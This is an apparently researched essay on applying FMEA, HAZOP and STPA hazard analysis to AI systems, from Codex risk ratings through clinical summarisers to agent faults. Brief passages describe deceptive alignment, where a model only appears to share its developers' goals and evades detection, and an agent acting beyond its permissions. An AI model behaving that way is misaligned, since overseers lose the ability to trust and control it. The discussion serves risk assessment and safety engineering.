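The team published a few simplified example entries. In one, about biased code, a programmer uses Codex to write software that classifies people by gender, Codex suggests code that assumes there are only two genders, and the finished application misgenders some of its users. The team rated this hazard 2B, which counts as unacceptable.

They then listed controls, including usage policies, clearer documentation, more careful selection of training data, and blocking some completions. Elsewhere they suggested making Codex wait until the user's intention is clear, so that it would not complete "f" to "female" but might complete "fem". They rated the hazard 2C with the controls in place. Its probability fell from probable to occasional and its rating from unacceptable to undesirable, which means upper management may accept it.

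Both parts of the rating are open to dispute. An application that misgenders people fits category 2 only loosely, because it is unlikely to put several of them in hospital. The team explains that the distribution of the harm was critical, but the index doesn't rate distribution separately. Another team might reasonably have chosen category 3, and 3B is only undesirable, so OpenAI would not have had to stop operations even without the controls. The step from B to C, which determines whether management can accept the risk, is also uncertain. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how much each control lowers the index is still an open question, and that answering it requires evaluating the controls over time.

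The other entry concerns safety-critical systems. Someone gives Codex a broad description of an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex successfully writes part of the system, which makes it easier for hostile states or groups to build systems that kill. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable. The controls limited how many requests a user could make and restricted the generation of helper functions, the small functions that larger programs call. With these controls, the rating became 3E.

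This change is odd. The limits might make it harder to build a weapon with Codex, but they wouldn't make a finished weapon any less deadly. One would expect them to lower the probability, which was already at the lowest level, not the severity. The required decision stays the same, since 1E and 3E are both acceptable with management review. The lower severity would matter if the probability later rose by one level, because 1D goes to upper management for a decision, while 3D remains acceptable with review.

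The probability could well rise, because the team chose E on the basis that Codex, in 2022, could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on more recent models for the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). They measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On new and harder tasks, mostly in software, public models reached up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so even an annual review could miss most of the change.

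These findings show that the stated reason for the E no longer applies to current models, so keeping the rating would require a new reason. They don't show that the right rating is now 1D or 1C, because METR's tasks are not weapons projects and completing a task half the time is far from the reliability that aerospace software needs. Khlaaf and colleagues had warned that the risk might increase as the model advanced, and called for continuous evaluation of its capabilities.

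### What AI laboratories report now

Neither FMEA nor HAZOP seems to have become standard practice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the safety frameworks of several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find hazards, but no systematic method. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers and researchers had still made comparatively little use of established hazard-analysis techniques on frontier AI.

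*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors, whom Raji and colleagues wanted to carry out the FMEA. The scores measure published commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests.

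OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, partly resembles the earlier Codex study. Staff test a model's capabilities against set tiers before they decide whether its risks are acceptable, and they estimate severity and probability for most of the risks covered. They also record why they accept a risk and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. Such a condition would have been useful alongside Codex's 1E rating. For example, it could have required the team to rate the hazard again once a model could build software across several modules.

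The framework refers to "a variety of structured processes" that OpenAI uses to identify risks but doesn't name any. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Biased code, a hazard that the Codex team rated unacceptable, doesn't fall under any of them.

More recently, OpenAI has turned to safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's September 2026 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release.

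A safety case still needs a hazard analysis, because its writers must know which hazards to argue about. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds no agreement on what those hazards are for frontier AI. For example, it is unclear whether giving a model the wrong goal is always a hazard or only when the model is superintelligent and deliberately scheming.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a possible FMEA entry for such a hazard. The component is the training meant to make a model follow human wishes. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", where a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and the cause is that the training rewards answers that trick human reviewers. An extended version of the entry rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, which would be a detection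 score of 9 or 10 on the scale manufacturers use for the RPN. To lower that score, developers would need a test that can recognise deception, which is much harder to build than a low-flow alarm.

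## How well component-level analysis fits learned systems

Analysts can rarely point to a part of a neural network as specific as a seized bearing in a pump. FMEA and HAZOP also assume that analysts can state what a system should do, list its failures and trace their effects, all of which are harder with a neural network.

### Entanglement

In a learned system, a change to one input or setting can alter all of the system's behaviour, a property called entanglement. Suppose engineers train a simple model to estimate the reactor's temperature from two equally accurate thermometers. The model learns to take roughly the average:

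estimate = 0.5 × first reading + 0.5 × second reading

If the engineers remove the second thermometer and retrain the model, the weight on the first rises to about 1. The first thermometer hasn't changed, but a 4°C error in it now shifts the estimate by about 4°C instead of 2°C. In the cooling circuit, by contrast, removing the strainer doesn't change what the valve does.

A large neural network has billions of weights, and a single round of training can change nearly all of them. Extra training on dark pictures, for example, could make a vision system worse in daylight. This is awkward for an FMEA, in which each row has its own remedy. When a plant fits a better flow alarm, the team can rescore just one row, but after retraining a network it would have to check every row again.

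In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners working on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies how they might use FMEA and a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Some thought it would be hard to break down a model's functions. One researcher said that a large model's functions are often spread through it and hard to assess "because the boundaries are not there anymore". Another found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which an FMEA needs at the start.

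These were first impressions. The participants weren't safety engineers, and they heard a five-minute introduction to each method before discussing it for ten minutes. Most of their comments were favourable, and they particularly liked the structure the methods offered. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier, more pessimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

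The participants also suggested getting around the problem by dividing something other than the network. An analyst could divide a food-tracking feature by its uses, such as logging a meal and informing the user, or divide the development process into steps such as collecting data, labelling it, training and evaluation.

### Dividing the product instead of the network

For a 2023 study of text-to-image models, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied FMEA and STPA, without adapting either, to three stages of a product's life. An STPA lists unsafe control actions, the ways an instruction or decision could lead to harm, rather than the failure modes listed in an FMEA.

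| Stage | What the analysis covered | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Six filters that prepare the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | A prompt filter, the image model and an image filter | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker who makes pictures for a client's storyboard | 11 | 9 |

The six filters came from the published description of Parti, a Google model, and remove material such as sensitive records, adult images and non-English text. For each filter, the analysis considered what would happen if it did nothing, caught too little, removed too much or behaved in some unintended way. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten mainly concerned picture quality. In one less obvious failure, the language filter deletes English words that are new or that only certain social groups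 use. The finished model then can't draw what those words describe, which could shut out artists from those groups.

At the integration stage, one failure mode was that a prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters. Like the language filter's failure, it is specific enough for a developer to test, and finding it required no knowledge of the network's layers. Both points are good evidence that the workaround is useful.

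But the workaround doesn't remove the entanglement. The image model appears in the integration analysis as a single item whose function is to generate 16 images per prompt. An FMEA can record that this item produces stereotyped pictures, but not which part of it is responsible. The filters' effects are also hard to predict, because a change to the training data can alter the whole model. The analyst can be fairly sure that a deleted word will be missing from the data, but has to train and test a model to learn what else changes. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture of these models is hard to break into components and hard to draw as an STPA diagram, so switching to STPA doesn't solve the problem.

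### Requirements that arrive too late

An STPA begins with the losses people want to avoid, such as loss of quality, diversity or reputation. The analyst identifies hazards that could lead to those losses, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, teams and software. For each control action in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe to skip it, do it wrongly, do it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen.

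In the data-processing diagram, a responsible-AI team decides what the training data must exclude, a product team designs the filters, and the filters act on the data. Applying "at the wrong time" to the first step produced a case that the FMEA hadn't listed, in which the responsible-AI team sends its requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. The training data could then be low-quality, harmful or unrepresentative even though every existing filter works as designed.

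The FMEA came close to finding this. In one row, sensitive data gets through because there was "no requirement to filter data for sensitive data". The row lists the missing requirement as a cause but goes no further, whereas STPA has the analyst ask who should have sent it and when. An FMEA analyst could ask this too by listing "send the requirements" as a step in the process, but STPA's diagram makes such handovers hard to leave out.

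FMEA and STPA each produced 47 entries over the three stages, so the counts don't favour either method. The counts also depend on how much each analysis covered. The FMEA of the filmmaker's work, for example, examined only three of its seven steps. Rismani and colleagues recommend FMEA for the team that processes the data, which could analyse its own work, and STPA for someone who can see across teams. They would start STPA earlier, because relations between teams and systems are often harder to change than individual steps.

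The researchers describe their six analyses as illustrative. The first author led all six, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on drafts. None of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked the results against published research and debate, which can confirm known problems but not new ones. One co-author, Andrew Smart, had also helped write the 2020 audit framework that recommended FMEA, so the favourable result comes partly from someone who had already advocated the method. The study shows that FMEA and STPA can produce plausible entries for a product built on a learned model, but not that a development team would otherwise have missed those problems.

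### Products with no fixed use

One failure mode in the filmmaker's analysis was that the artist picks an image that could harm its audience. Rismani and colleagues note that whether this is a failure depends on the artist's intent, since some art is meant to provoke. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews had a similar concern about language and image models with no defined application or with many. For example, leaving out a detail may improve a birthday poem but could kill someone in a list of a patient's medicines.

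The deviation classes that McDermid and colleagues proposed are one response. Another is to analyse a single task, as Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) did for discharge summaries in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. These summaries tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. A panel of eight experts listed 14 failure modes, drawing on published research and brainstorming. They kept FMECA's ratings of occurrence, severity and detectability but used five-point scales.

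The reviewers rated finished summaries, so they didn't need to know how the model worked. GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available language model, wrote 36 summaries from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. The reviewers marked them independently in two rounds and agreed more in the second. Their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present, and good on severity and detectability. "Moderate to substantial" conventionally means scores from 0.41 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on average.

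This is more than OpenAI reported for its Codex ratings, but agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the method prevented any harm. Reviewers who share a blind spot will agree with each other, and the records of four patients can include only a few of the conditions a hospital treats. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses FMEA to assess checks on radiotherapy, cautions that FMEA scores do not measure risk directly.

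A failure can also happen after analysts have listed it. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes an FMEA carried out before a test of software that rewrites heart-scan reports for patients. One of the three failure modes the FMEA listed was that the software might invent clinical implications. In the test, the software wrongly inferred in one report that the patient had received pacemaker treatment. This was roughly the kind of error the FMEA had anticipated, but the precautions didn't stop it.

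Experts' lists also have gaps. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, language models generated risks that experts had missed in an FMEA of an automated radiotherapy planning tool. Clinical users confirmed that some of these were relevant in practice, especially those concerning accountability and the software's limitations. Language models may be an easy way to lengthen a list, but the result also shows how hard it is to know when a list is complete.

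FMEA becomes workable once the task is fixed, but the analysis then covers only that task. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review, suggests that failures may be specific to each task. Only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients. A hospital that also used the same model to answer patients' questions would need another analysis, and the company that trained the model can't analyse every use its customers think of.

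Feedback from real use would be a better test of the list than agreement between reviewers. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which doctors used AI-written text in their final note 57% of the time. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, and missing details remained the main concern. The study didn't test an FMECA, but a hospital could compare such feedback with the 14 failure modes to see which problems the experts didn't predict.

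### Tracing failures through an AI agent

Effects are harder to trace when a model acts as an agent, planning steps, calling other software and using the results to decide what to do next. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 publicly available agent projects. They recorded each fault's type, root cause and the symptom developers saw. They conclude that failures "rarely remain localized". In one case, a function returned nothing when the next component expected a pair of values, and the program crashed there.

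An FMEA works best when faults of the same type usually have the same effect. One kind of symptom accounted for 10 of 13 faults in displaying the user interface, but the most common symptom of faults in calling the language model accounted for only 10 of 28.

Reasoning backwards from symptom to cause gave similarly mixed results. When software failed to install, the cause in 26 of 28 cases was a change in other software it relied on. When an agent behaved oddly, for example by repeating steps or losing track of a conversation, the most common cause was difficulty keeping track of the agent's "state", its record of what it has done and learned so far. This accounted for 12 of 24 cases. Component-level analysis therefore seems to suit the conventional software around an agent better than the agent's own behaviour.

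The figures show which faults, symptoms and causes occurred together, but not whether one produced another. They may also make tracing look easier than it is, because Shah and colleagues studied problems that developers had reported and closed, along with accepted repairs. Faults that nobody noticed or could explain are probably missing. One developer they surveyed said that in many failures "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong", and such errors may never appear in a bug report.

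Analyzing one failure at a time, as FMEA does, causes further problems when several agents check one another. Two checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they use the same model and miss the same actions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the system look safer than it was.

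*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that dividing a complex system into components misses what arises from their interactions. A product built on a frontier model also has input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident procedures, and each could pass its own test while the combination is unsafe. STPA examines the connections between these parts and covers hazards that arise without any part failing. As evidence that the method takes little staff time, the paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

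That estimate was made with hindsight and did not concern AI. The paper also compares STPA mainly with AI companies' informal methods, not with a well-run FMEA or HAZOP, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Its argument is a good reason to examine interactions but doesn't show that STPA is the only way to do so.

### An FMEA for agents

Pan and colleagues defend FMEA by extending what counts as a failure. Their "AI-FMEA" covers four levels, and a single incident can involve all of them.

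| Level | Example of a failure | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model presents an unsupported claim as fact | Check the claim against its source |
| Operational loop | The agent relies on outdated memory or retries without limit | Validate each step and allow it to be undone |
| Agentic conduct | The agent acts beyond its permissions | Use a separate check that the agent can't override |
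| Network and governance | Agents lose important details as they pass work along | Verify the result independently |

One example is a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician believes it and does the wrong thing, although no component seems to have failed on its own. A traditional FMEA of the search software, the model and the technician could miss this. AI-FMEA would look for failures where one component passes information to the next. A HAZOP could probably find it too, by applying the guide word "other than" to the procedure that reaches the technician.

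Nobody seems to have tested AI-FMEA on working agents. Pan and colleagues list twelve failure modes in a table with their causes, warning signs and controls. The table has no columns for effects or severity, so an analyst would still have to trace each failure's effects, which is difficult with agents. Their three case studies concern self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack, and simulated errors in a car's perception software. They acknowledge that their recommended controls are sound engineering practice whose effect on reliability in use has not been measured.

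The perception study, by Fenglian Pan and others, does suggest how an analyst could keep the components and still account for their interactions. The researchers introduced errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. They then modelled each module's error rate as a sum:

error rate = the module's own rate + the extra rate triggered by errors in other modules

Accounting for dependence between modules fitted the data better than treating them as independent. Applying the same approach to agents would require records of which failures followed which and how often each agent had the chance to fail.

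An FMEA occurrence score needs to account for how many opportunities a system had to fail. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo's test cars in California left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, while Zoox's was about seven times as high, at 0.593. An occurrence score based on the raw counts would have wrongly ranked Waymo as worse than Zoox.

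For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be hours of work or the number of calls they make to other software. Pan and colleagues found no long-term public record that links agents' failures to such figures. Without one, an analyst filling in the occurrence column has much the same problem as a researcher in Rismani and colleagues' 2022 interviews, who said of some future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".
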